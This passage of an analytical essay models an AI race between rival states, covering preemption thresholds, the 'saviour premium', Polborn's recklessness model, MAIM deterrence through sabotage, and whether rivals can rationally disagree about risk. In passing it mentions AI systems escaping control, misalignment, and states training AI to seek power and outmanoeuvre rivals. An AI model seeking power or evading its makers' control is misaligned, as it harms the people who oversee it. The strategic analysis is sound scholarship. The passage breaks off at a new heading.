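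Above a second threshold, the survival threshold, the leader expects to gain from deployment overall. This threshold is V_S = (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), and it does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, a state deploys even though it expects a loss, because it expects a larger loss if its rival deploys first.

Suppose that V = 1, I = 0.1, π = 0.8 and the winner takes everything (S = 0). The preemption threshold is then 0.125. If D is 10, the survival threshold is 2.625, so V lies between the two thresholds. The leader's expected payoff is −1.3 and the follower's is −2. Doubling D to 20 lowers these payoffs to −3.3 and −4, but the advantage of leading is still 0.7 (own calculation).

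Two of Tan's propositions contain algebraic slips. He states that the suicide region exists only if D exceeds an amount that depends on V, but neither threshold depends on V. Comparing the thresholds gives the condition D > IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)), so when S = 0 the region exists for any D above zero. In that case, Tan's printed condition instead describes when a leader expects a loss at a particular V, which happens in the example once D exceeds 3.5. He also writes that V_P − V_S grows with D, but it is V_S − V_P that grows. His claim that the region widens as catastrophe becomes more harmful still holds after both corrections (own calculation).

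In Tan's basic model, a worse catastrophe (a larger D) has no effect on the race. The preemption threshold stays where it was, so states deploy in exactly the same circumstances as before, but more of those deployments become expected losses. If both states come to think catastrophe more probable, the race slows a little, because π falls and the preemption threshold rises. At π = 0.5, the advantage of leading in the example falls from 0.7 to 0.4 (own calculation).

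### Would the rival really go ahead?

Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence. When both sides can retaliate, a state that refrains from a first strike preserves the peace and gets about 0. The harm from war then counts only against striking, so the value needed to justify a strike rises with D. Tan's formula for that value is the same as V_S with S = 0. The two results differ because Tan assumes that the rival holds its fire in the nuclear case but deploys in the AI case. If the AI rival would also wait, a state that waited would get 0, and D would deter deployment just as it deters a first strike.

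The model compares leading only with following, not with a world in which nobody deploys. Suppose the two states in the example, with D = 10, decide simultaneously whether to deploy. Each gets 0 if neither deploys. A state gets −1.3 if it alone deploys, −2 if only its rival does, and −1.65 on average if both try and each is equally likely to be first (own calculation). This is an assurance game, as is every case in the suicide region, because a leader there expects a loss but still does better than a follower. A larger D therefore also widens the range of conditions in which mutual restraint could be stable.

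Abraham and colleagues reached their coordination result by allowing both countries in their model to keep to the baseline pace and avoid the shared cost. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the race a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and argue that the assumptions that might move the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the period before a race starts. In his model, the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default.

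The older theory of preemption gives a reason to accept that default instead of simply assuming it. If V stays at 1 and D at 10, and safety research advances at λ = 0.2 a year, a state without a rival would wait at least 12.5 years, until π reached 0.92, before deployment was worth the risk. With a rival, each state would gain by deploying just before the other's planned date. Knowing this, each would keep moving its own date earlier as long as leading was better than following. They would stop only once the date was about six months into the research, when π is 0.1 and both states expect a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe (own calculation).

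Governments probably would not carry the logic that far. Each would have to be confident, at every step, that the other was about to move and that no warning or agreement could stop it. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed a rival to be far from deployment, the leader would ignore the competition and wait until V reached the survival threshold, although he expects a sprint once both sides come close. His default also may not describe the present. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that assumed China was racing could cause it to race.

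### When each side thinks itself safer

Tan's second result does make fear speed up the race. He supposes that a state believes it would handle AGI more safely than its rival would, so that π_self is greater than π_rival. With S = 0, the advantage of leading becomes

L − F = π_self·V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

The last term, which Tan calls the saviour premium, is the harm that a state expects to prevent by deploying first. The expected harms no longer cancel, because the state thinks they depend on who deploys. The following values use V = 1, I = 0.1 and π_self = 0.8 (own calculation).

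| Harm from catastrophe (D) | Payoff from leading | Advantage of leading if π_rival = 0.8 | Advantage of leading if π_rival = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | −1.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | −3.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |

At D = 10, a state that puts its rival's chance of failure at 0.3 and its own at 0.2 would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, because it values the reduction in risk at 1 and deployment costs 0.1. Believing that catastrophe is more probable can also strengthen the incentive to deploy first. If the state raised its estimate of its own chance of failure to 0.3 and its rival's to 0.45, keeping the same ratio, its advantage from leading at D = 10 would rise from 1.7 to 2.1 (own calculation).

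Tan considers only states that think themselves safer, but the formula also applies to states that think their rival is safer. A state that puts its own safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.9 would prefer to follow by a margin of 0.3 when D is 10, and a larger D would strengthen that preference (own calculation). If both states agreed that A was the safer developer, enough fear would make A hurry and B stand aside. If each thinks itself safer than the other, both hurry, and at least one of them is mistaken about which is safer.

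This disagreement differs from the one in the standing example, where A and B dispute how dangerous the technology is whoever wins. To combine them, suppose that A expects a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins the race and a 40 per cent risk if B wins. If B races, A's payoff from racing is then 1.15 higher than from yielding, up from 0.7. If A valued catastrophe at −20 instead of −10, the difference would be 1.65. A would still prefer mutual restraint, and the minimum chance of B holding back that would persuade A to do the same would fall from 33 to 24 per cent (own calculation). Greater fear therefore makes A race harder if B is certain to race, but also makes A more willing to risk holding back if B might do so too.

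The effect is weaker if a state can pause without giving up the race, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues. With equal capability, W = 1 and σ = 0.2, a state that thinks racing is equally risky in either state's hands pauses against a racing rival once it puts the loss from catastrophe above 2.16. If it thinks the rival would run a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and it would run a 15 per cent risk at the same speed, it pauses only above 4.9. A small doubt about the rival's competence would not be enough for fear to make the state keener to race. That happens if it puts the rival's risk above about 42 per cent, when no loss is large enough to make it pause (own calculation).

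As evidence that developers reason this way, Tan cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, Elon Musk's presentation of xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Sam Altman's case for a democratic, American-led AGI as a hedge against authoritarian ones. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that all three had given fairly high estimates of the risk, about 10 to 25 per cent, while their companies kept developing AI. That conduct fits the saviour premium, but it fits equally well with the plain Case 2 calculation, in which a company expects others to go ahead regardless. Somebody who mainly wanted the prize would also have good reason to talk about safety. Tan also observes that the American and Chinese efforts accelerated in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were raising the alarm, but governments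 that disbelieved the experts would have done the same.

### The most reckless player sets the pace

The states in Tan's model choose only when to deploy. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies players who choose how tightly to restrict a technology. His historical example is the atomic bomb, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American project, at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to take any chance of that. He later set the limit of acceptable risk at about three in a million, and the work continued when the calculated risk was slightly lower.

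In the model, each of N players chooses a level of recklessness x. Catastrophe occurs if any player's x reaches an unknown critical level, so its probability depends only on the highest x chosen. If there is no catastrophe, each player's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α. A high α means that a small lead is almost certain to be decisive. Catastrophe is worth −1, losing 0, and winning w (π in Polborn's notation).

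A player who is less reckless than somebody else can loosen its restrictions without adding to the danger, and it improves its chance of winning by doing so. In any equilibrium without randomising, all players therefore choose the same x, even if they value winning differently. The player who values winning most has the strongest reason to go beyond that level, so it alone determines which levels are stable. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because nobody can reduce the danger alone. More restrained equilibria can exist too, but only if

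(N − 1)/N² × αw/(1 + w/N) ≤ ε,

where w is the highest value that any player places on winning and ε is the percentage fall in the chance of survival when x rises by 1 per cent. If survival falls from 0.6 to 0.588, for example, ε is 2.

With two players, w = 0.1 and α = 3, the left side is 0.071. If the risk of catastrophe is proportional to x, the safest equilibrium has a 6.7 per cent risk. If α is 30 instead, the risk is 42 per cent, even though the benefit of winning is only a tenth as large as the harm from catastrophe.

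Polborn also finds that the race is most dangerous with two rivals, as long as w is at most 1. With more players, a slight increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, but the catastrophe it might cause is just as bad for the player who causes it. This result relies on the condition above, which covers only slight increases. When there are many players, a large increase can benefit a player even if a slight one does not, because a player with a one-in-ten chance of winning gains a great deal by overtaking all the others. The table gives the risk in the safest equilibrium for w = 0.1, first from Polborn's formula and then after checking increases of every size (own calculation).

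| Players | α = 3, formula | α = 3, all jumps | α = 30, formula | α = 30, all jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Two is still the worst number of rivals in these examples, but adding more helps much less than the formula implies. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals because only the winner's precautions matter in their model.

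Polborn assumes that all players agree on how fast the danger grows with recklessness, but his first result holds without that assumption. A player below the highest x adds no danger by catching up, whatever it believes about the danger, so all players still choose the same x. When they disagree about the danger but value winning equally, the player who thinks a little more recklessness adds the least risk determines that x.

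Suppose, as in the standing example, that A thinks every level of recklessness is six times as dangerous as B does. With α = 3 and w = 0.1, B puts the risk at 6.7 per cent in the safest equilibrium. A puts the risk of the same policy at 40 per cent and matches it anyway (own calculation).

How hard a player races, however, depends on how much it thinks precautions help, and a very frightened player may think they help little. Suppose B believes that the risk rises steadily from zero with full precautions to 10 per cent with none, while A believes that it rises only from 30 per cent to 31. B would be willing to stop two-thirds of the way from full precautions to none, but A sees almost nothing to gain from caution and wants to abandon precautions entirely, and B follows (own calculation). A fatalist can therefore drive the race even though it is the more frightened player. This would also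 explain why a government might relax its precautions in response to a warning that the technology is uncontrollable.

Polborn assumes that players can be more reckless without investing more. He notes that if higher x required expensive investment, players who cared much less about winning might stay behind the rest. The same would presumably be true of a pessimist who thought it unlikely that anyone would survive to collect the prize.

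### The unilateralist's curse

Tan describes the saviour premium as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, a term from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). In the paper's example, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge this harmful, but one judges it beneficial and goes ahead, affecting the whole world.

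In their model, N agents all want what is best for everyone. An initiative has the same true value whoever undertakes it, but each agent sees only an estimate containing a random error, and acts if that estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29 per cent with two agents and 58 per cent with five (own calculation from their formula). The chance rises even though no agent's judgement is biased, because the most optimistic agent determines whether the initiative goes ahead.

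The curse differs from the saviour premium in several ways. It arises when it makes no difference who acts, whereas the premium exists only because a state thinks it matters who acts. Under the curse, the agent who sees the least danger acts, while Tan's saviour may see a great deal of danger. Tan's states also want the prize for themselves, but Bostrom and colleagues remove self-interest to show that the problem occurs without it. Finally, the curse requires someone to be wrong, whereas a state that thinks it is safer than its rival may be right, and its decision to lead could then reduce the danger. The two ideas are most alike when both states overrate their own safety, because each then acts on its own error, which the other could have corrected.

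In the running example, the unilateralist's curse describes B better than A. B races in Case 2 because it has the lower estimate of the risk, and that estimate settles the matter for both. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a rational agent should allow for this by asking what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one of their examples, agents who do so act only if they estimate its value to be at least 0.54 when there are two of them, or at least 1 when there are four. A forum post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse depends on how the agents reason, though people often treat it as a flaw in collective action by agents of any kind. B could make the same correction, but it has less reason to if it wants the prize for itself.

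The curse also limits Polborn's finding that two rivals are worse than many. He holds the preferences of the most reckless player fixed as the number of players grows, but if states' beliefs vary, a larger group is likely to include a bolder state. With w = 0.1 and α = 3, moving from two players to ten lowers the highest risk the boldest player will accept, by its own estimate, from 6.7 to 3.4 per cent. The ten will therefore be more reckless if the boldest of them thinks the technology less than about half as dangerous as the boldest of the two does (own calculation).

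## Can a more fearful state deter a less fearful one?

In Case 2, where a lone racer is as dangerous as two, state A races only because it expects B to race. If A could make B hold back, both states would get 0 instead of −3 for A and −0.5 for B. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that no rival is certain to race regardless of what happens, and that deterrence is one way to influence a rival's choice. To deter B, A must make B expect a worse result from racing than from holding back.

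Fear of catastrophe can keep a state from racing, but only if that state feels the fear. State A, which puts the risk at 0.30, would not race alone, while State B, which puts it at 0.05, would. A might still restrain B by threatening to sabotage or attack B's project. B would only have to believe that A considers the technology that dangerous and would act on that view, even if B disagrees with it.

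### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a system of such threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that foresees this has less reason to try. The possible attacks range from covert interference with training, through open cyberattacks, to physical strikes on data centres as a last resort.

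The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) consider this the most plausible route to dominance and also a plausible way to lose control. Waiting is risky for rivals because a state that already had superintelligence might be able to block any attack. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, objects that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years under most projections, and that states able to inspect each other's projects could set earlier limits.

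According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such deterrence requires clear red lines that rivals can monitor, the ability to carry out the threat, and the will to follow through. Whether a state has that will depends on its own beliefs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project is at risk of attack if any rival considers it unacceptably dangerous. The most alarmed state with the means to attack therefore has something close to a veto. In Polborn's model and under the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, the boldest player decides how far everyone goes.

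Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's AI project threatens other states' survival whether the rival loses control of its AI or keeps control and uses it to dominate them. If so, even a state that saw no risk of catastrophe would have a motive to sabotage the project, because it could still fear domination.

### When is the threat credible?

A threat is credible if the state making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Suppose that B races while A holds back. A then expects to lose (1 − q)l + qc. Sabotage costs A an amount k and succeeds with probability s, in which case B's project stops and A loses nothing beyond k. Sabotage is better than doing nothing if

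k < s[(1 − q)l + qc].

A state could also respond to a racing rival by racing itself, so its threat to attack is credible only if it would also prefer attacking to racing. The table gives the highest cost at which each state would carry out an attack with a 50% chance of success (own calculation). In the middle row, A puts the risk from a lone racer at 0.08 and B puts it at one sixth of that.

| | A, if it could only yield | B, if it could only yield | A, if it could also race | B, if it could also race |
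|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (q = 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never attacks |
| Between the cases | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.86 | Never attacks |
| Case 2 (q = p) | 1.85 | 0.725 | 1.15 | Never attacks |

At k = 1 in Case 2, only the threat from A, the more fearful state, is credible. A expects −2.85 from holding back and attacking, slightly better than the −3 it expects from racing, while B would race.

In Case 1, A's fear does not strengthen its threat, because yielding already protects it from catastrophe, so an attack could only save it from defeat. Between the cases, A still ranks the outcomes as a player in chicken would, and it would yield to B if it could not attack. But at k = 0.7, A is also the only state with a credible threat. The fear that makes A yield in a race can therefore give it leverage once it can stop its rival.

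The table also bears on the argument that the threat of domination alone would make states attack. At the odds in Case 2, fear of domination gives a capable state as much reason to race as to sabotage, because an attack that works half the time and a race with even chances protect it from defeat equally well. Making defeat worse therefore does not raise the limits in the last two columns. Fear of catastrophe does raise them, because a successful attack removes the danger and joining the race does not.

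By contrast, if a state had no hope of winning the race and considered defeat as bad as catastrophe (l = 10), it would accept losses of up to 5 to carry out the same attack, whatever its estimate of the risk (own calculation). Hendrycks and Khoja give Russia as an example of a country with a weak AI programme that might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their models.

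### Would the threat stop the rival?

A credible threat may still fail to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state that halts its programme ends up about as badly off as if a rival had destroyed it. A state that expects sabotage may therefore continue and hope to avoid it.

The standing example supports the objection. In Case 2, B expects 0.45 from racing alone. If A's attack would succeed half the time and only return B to 0, B would still expect 0.225 from racing, more than the 0 it would get from holding back. To deter B, a successful attack must also do damage worth more than 0.45 to B, for example by destroying expensive equipment. A threat could deter B even if B saw no risk of catastrophe, but the damage would then have to exceed 1 (own calculation).

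Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival. Protecting a project from attack would take resources that the rival could otherwise use for research. If other states threatened only the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the rival might also choose safer ones. Limiting the threat in this way makes deterrence considerably easier, because the threat has to outweigh only what B gains by using the dangerous method instead of a safer one. However, A must be able to tell which method B is using.

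B must also believe that A is afraid. Suppose that a successful attack would do B damage worth 1, but B is unsure whether A puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.30 or, like B, at 0.05. If A's estimate is 0.30, A would hold back but attack if B raced. If it is 0.05, A would race, and B would be better off racing too. B holds back only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that A's estimate is 0.30. If the damage were worth 2, 55 per cent would be enough (own calculation).

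A is unlikely to make B that sure just by saying it is afraid. An unafraid A has a reason to exaggerate its fear, as it may in a negotiation, because if B holds back, A can race alone and get 0.45 instead of −0.5. B can also learn little from A's conduct before the crisis, since in Case 2 both a frightened state and an unafraid one race if they expect their rival to race and cannot stop it.

### Striking first and escalation

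B might attack as well as defend. If both states are already racing in Case 2, knocking out A's project would let B race alone, which B values at 0.45, compared with −0.5 for racing against A. An attack with an even chance of success would therefore be worth up to 0.475 to B. If A meant to go on racing, a similar attack on B would be worth only 0.35 to A, because A fears even a race it runs alone (own calculation). Sabotage that takes few resources may therefore appeal more to the bold state than to the fearful one. A's advantage lies in attacks that take many resources and end the race altogether.

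Root models what could happen when both sides find sabotage worthwhile. In his first model, the United States and China interact once, and each sabotages the other even though cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. He then adds potential AGI-enabled "wonder weapons," repeated interaction, and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each addition makes the competition worse. Repetition often helps rivals cooperate, but it may fail here because one breakthrough could end the relationship, as Abraham and colleagues' repeated model suggests.

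Root's last extension adds risks that accumulate over time, including misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. These risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. But if only one state believed they were accumulating, only that state would see a new reason to cooperate. The other would still face roughly the same incentives as in the earlier models, which favor sabotage. The fearful state might then use its own capacity for sabotage to bargain, but it could not rely on the danger itself to persuade its rival to cooperate.

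A's loss from an attack, k, also includes any retaliation by the victim. Suppose the attack itself lowers A's payoff by 0.5 and may start a nuclear war that A considers as bad as an AI catastrophe. In Case 2, A would attack only if it put the chance of war below 6.5 per cent. If A's estimate of the catastrophe risk rose from 0.30 to 0.60, it would accept a chance of war of up to 23 per cent (own calculation). Greater fear makes A's threat more credible, but it also makes A more willing to risk a war if the threat fails.

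### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

MAIM takes its name and part of its logic from mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. In Tan's account, victory must be worth more to justify a first strike when nuclear war would be worse or when the strike is less likely to disarm the enemy. If the strike itself lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.1 and retaliation would lower it by 10, victory must raise it by more than 2.6 when the chance of disarming the enemy is 80 per cent, but by more than 91 when that chance is only 10 per cent (own calculation from his formula).

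In Tan's model of an AI race, the harm from catastrophe cancels out instead. He adds that no second strike is possible, because the leader will either keep control of its AGI and dominate the follower, or lose control and ruin both. A rival can therefore act only before deployment, which is when it would attack under MAIM.

Adding sabotage to Tan's model makes the size of the disaster matter again. In the previous section's example, with D = 10, a state gets −1.3 if it deploys first and −2 if its rival does. If an attack had a one-half chance of stopping the rival and returning both payoffs to 0, the state would prefer attacking to deploying first as long as the attempt itself lowered its payoff by less than 0.3. At D = 20 the limit would be 1.3 (own calculation). A successful attack prevents the disaster, so a worse disaster makes attacking more attractive. A rival that expected to lose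 more than 0.7 from sabotage would no longer gain by deploying first.

Mutual assured destruction discourages first strikes, while MAIM depends on them. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on each side's confidence that it could retaliate, he writes, whereas under MAIM each side would be watching for the moment to attack, with no obvious threshold for doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence unstable, and that communication and inspection under MAIM would reduce the danger. They also defend some ambiguity about red lines, pointing out that the United States has deterred devastating cyberattacks on its power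 grid without saying exactly what would trigger a response.

Ambiguity is harder to manage when the rivals disagree about the risk. In a nuclear crisis, both sides know roughly what a missile would do. In an AI race, B might consider a training run routine while A sees it as an intolerable gamble, so B could cross A's line without realising it had come close. A would have to explain its threshold in some detail, since B could not infer it from its own estimate of the danger.

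Mazarr also doubts the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are easy to damage, because the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. These claims partly concern different aims, since A might be able to interrupt one advanced project even if it could not destroy a country's AI industry. But A would need to know that the interruption was enough.

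Their recommendations about protection conflict more directly. Mazarr wants states to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and to disperse and defend their own. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. In Case 2 at k = 1, if B's defences cut the success rate of A's attack from 50 to below 46 per cent, A would go back to racing (own calculation). Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance gives one side overwhelming power. That would weaken the fear of defeat, but a state like A could still fear losing control. Mazarr accepts that states might attack if they believed, rightly or wrongly, that the change would be sudden.

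### Can sabotage buy more than time?

A successful attack may only delay a project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether repeated sabotage would be viable. If B restarted after every setback and each attack could fail, B would eventually complete the project. A would have carried out several attacks and still faced the original danger, unless the delay had made the technology safer or changed B's mind.

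Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect the delay to be temporary. Attacking a data centre would not stop improvements in algorithms and hardware, because these do not depend on large computer clusters in particular places. The two argue that developers could eventually surpass today's most advanced AI without the big data centres that are now convenient targets.

Better protection could make the remaining threats more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that well-funded projects might use AI systems to find and repair security flaws, and that improved surveillance could expose saboteurs. They also note that few cyberattacks have had a severe effect, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, only missiles would be left. A state could then start a nuclear war by firing on a data centre where it mistakenly believed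 its rival was training its most advanced system.

They add that MAIM works only if the leading states already believe in it. Each must think that its rivals see frontier AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance, and would attack. A government that does not realize this might go ahead without expecting an attack. This seems especially likely if it considers the technology safe and dismisses foreign warnings as propaganda.

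Deterrence could also encourage AI systems to seek power, because states competing under it might train them to police and outmanoeuvre rival states. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, and that a slower race would leave more time to learn how to control it. They leave open whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk overall.

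They do not reject deterrence either. A race to AGI also increases the risk of nuclear war, and they cannot say whether deterrence would increase it more. They think threats would deserve particular attention if strong evidence showed that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance was imminent and states could still do little to reduce the danger. But when the rivals disagree about the risk, A may find the evidence strong enough long before B does, and B would then see A's attempt to prevent a catastrophe as an unprovoked attack.

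## Can rational rivals go on disagreeing about the risk?

In the running example, state A puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.30 and state B puts it at 0.05. Each knows the other's estimate, and neither changes its own. Many game theorists doubt that two rational players could behave like this. If B is as competent as A, it presumably has some reason for its low estimate, and A ought to take that into account.

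The doubt that rational rivals can go on disagreeing goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. As Aumann (1976) summarises his view in *Agreeing to Disagree*, people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. This view, known as the Harsanyi doctrine, implies that rational players share a prior, the probability they start from before seeing any evidence. Their posteriors, the probabilities they reach afterwards, can differ only because they have seen different evidence.

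### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior for an event if their posteriors are common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Two people meet this condition if they tell each other their estimates and trust each other.

The proof starts from the most specific fact, E, that is common knowledge between A and B. A's private evidence could take several forms that fit E, but A's estimate must be the same in all of them, or it would not be common knowledge. If that estimate is 0.30, the probability of catastrophe given E alone is also 0.30, because it is an average of A's estimates across those forms. By the same reasoning, if B's estimate is 0.05, the probability given E is 0.05. But players with the same prior must assign catastrophe the same probability given E, so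 the two estimates cannot differ.

Rational rivals can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann shows this with an abstract example of four possible states of the world, adapted here to AI (own calculation). Suppose A and B both initially put the risk of catastrophe at 0.30, and B runs a safety test. A sound test always gives the right answer, while a flawed one passes everything. Both rivals think there is a 12 per cent chance (7 in 57) that the test is flawed. A's experts discover that it is flawed but do not see the result. B sees a pass but does not know about the flaw. A's estimate therefore stays at 0.30, while B's falls to 0.05.

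The two now exchange estimates. A announces 0.30, and B learns nothing from this because A would have announced the same figure if it had found the test sound. B announces 0.05, and A infers that the technology passed. Each now knows the other's estimate, and they still disagree. A knows that the pass is worthless, so it announces 0.30 again. If the test had been sound, A would have lowered its estimate to zero on learning of the pass, so B realises that the test was flawed and raises its own estimate to 0.30, even though A has given no reasons.

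Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges always end in agreement if the players share a prior and each side's evidence can take only a finite number of forms. The two sides can repeat the same conflicting figures for any number of rounds before they agree. They may also settle on a different figure from the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose that two unrelated claims each have a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that catastrophe will follow exactly when both are true or both are false. Each state knows whether one of the claims is true. Both states put the risk at 0.50 and agree immediately, although their combined evidence would show whether catastrophe will follow.

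These complications are rare in a mathematical sense. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that, with probability 1, the players need only one step to reach the estimate they would have reached by pooling their evidence. In the story above, the delay depends on A giving exactly 0.30 whether or not the test is flawed. If the two figures differed even slightly, A's first announcement would reveal whether the test was flawed.

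Real estimates are vaguer than that, and someone who hears only a number learns little about how much evidence supports it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. One person has seen three heads and a tail, the other has seen three tails and a head, and neither knows how many tosses the other saw. Each may give more weight to their own tosses at first, so agreement takes longer.

An outsider would also find it hard to tell from a long quarrel whether two governments had different priors. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite exchange of estimates could be the opening of a rational conversation between people with a common prior, unless one side claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. However, the proof constructs private evidence to fit each transcript, and for a quarrel lasting years that evidence might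 have to be very peculiar.

### The case against a shared prior

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists let utilities, but not prior probabilities, differ from person to person. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both separately for each decision maker. If one state can care more than another about losing a race, it is not obvious why it cannot also start with a different estimate of the risk.

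Morris also used Aumann's theorem to argue against the common prior assumption. People who share a prior could never openly disagree, but apparently rational people do so all the time, so the assumption will fail to explain much of the world. Economists have often replied that without common priors a theorist could explain any behaviour by choosing suitable beliefs. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, answers that economists already let preferences vary from person to person, which is no less arbitrary. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also denies that "anything can happen" once the assumption is dropped. The basic game is an example, since the beliefs 0.30 and 0.05 still give exactly one equilibrium in each of Cases 1 and 2.

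Morris's argument is weaker than it looks, though. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman points out that Aumann's proof also assumes four things are common knowledge: which prior the players share, that each updates on it by the rules of probability, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. He shows that if any one of these assumptions is relaxed, people with a common prior can disagree even when their estimates are common knowledge. Governments could easily fail the last condition. If A thinks that B's officials may have received false reports from their own laboratories, A need not give much weight to B's low estimate of the risk.

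Faruk Gul objects in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998, reprinted in 2023) that it is unclear what a common prior would be. According to Hédoin, Gul considers two readings. On the first, a prior is a belief that the players actually held before their evidence arrived, but nothing guarantees that their priors were the same or that each knew the other's. The American and Chinese governments, for instance, never held a joint estimate of AI risk before collecting evidence. On the second reading, a model describes only what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. The prior is then just a notational device, and an assumption about it has no clear meaning.

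Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, as the situations in an axiom often are. He proved that if players with the same information always have the same probabilities, and all update correctly, then they have a common prior. Hédoin considers this circular, because the first condition already contains the conclusion. The standing example assumes that the players have different priors and that this is common knowledge. Aumann rejected this idea too, saying that there was no evidence or argument that such a situation was tenable. Hédoin's counterexample is sports betting, where people with the same information disagree and bet money on it.

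Hanson (2006) also defends common priors by asking where priors come from. If B's optimism came from an accident of its history unrelated to how dangerous AI is, B would struggle to explain why its prior deserved more trust than A's. Hanson argues that rational players who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. B could still keep its estimate if it thought its history had taught it something, such as how often predictions of disaster turn out to be false. A would then have to dispute that explanation of B's optimism.

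### Which view fits AI risk?

Economists usually justify common priors by saying that enough shared experience will remove initial differences. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) questions that claim in general, and the claim is especially weak for AI catastrophe. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind in the model, so rivals have no record of failures from which to calculate a rate. Years without a disaster are also evidence, but rivals can disagree about how much weight to give them.

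Two people might agree on the odds in a lottery by applying the same rule, but Hédoin adds that the right probability for a social event depends on how others will behave, and so on what they believe. A rule for choosing priors is useful to a player only if that player expects the others to follow it too. The danger from AI is partly technical and partly social, since it depends on how careful rival developers will be.

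People who know the technology well give different estimates. Growiec and Prettner's figures for Altman, Amodei and Musk ranged from about 10 to 25 per cent, although the three presumably follow much of the same research. A dispute within that range would matter less in the running example than the one between A and B, because even the lowest figure is close to the threshold of 0.10. Three executives are a poor guide to the spread among experts, and they have commercial reasons for what they say in public.

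Rivals probably disagree partly because they have seen different evidence, since companies and governments keep some test results secret. Bias may also contribute. Aumann allowed that people who respect each other might still suspect each other of systematic errors, and he reported the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people disregard unpleasant information. The doctrine therefore seems most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a particular system can evade a particular safeguard, where one side may well have seen a result that the other has not. It is much less convincing for the question that matters most in the race, whether anyone could control a system far more capable than any that exists. The available evidence bears on that question only indirectly, and two competent governments could reasonably interpret it differently.

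### What is a rival's calm worth?

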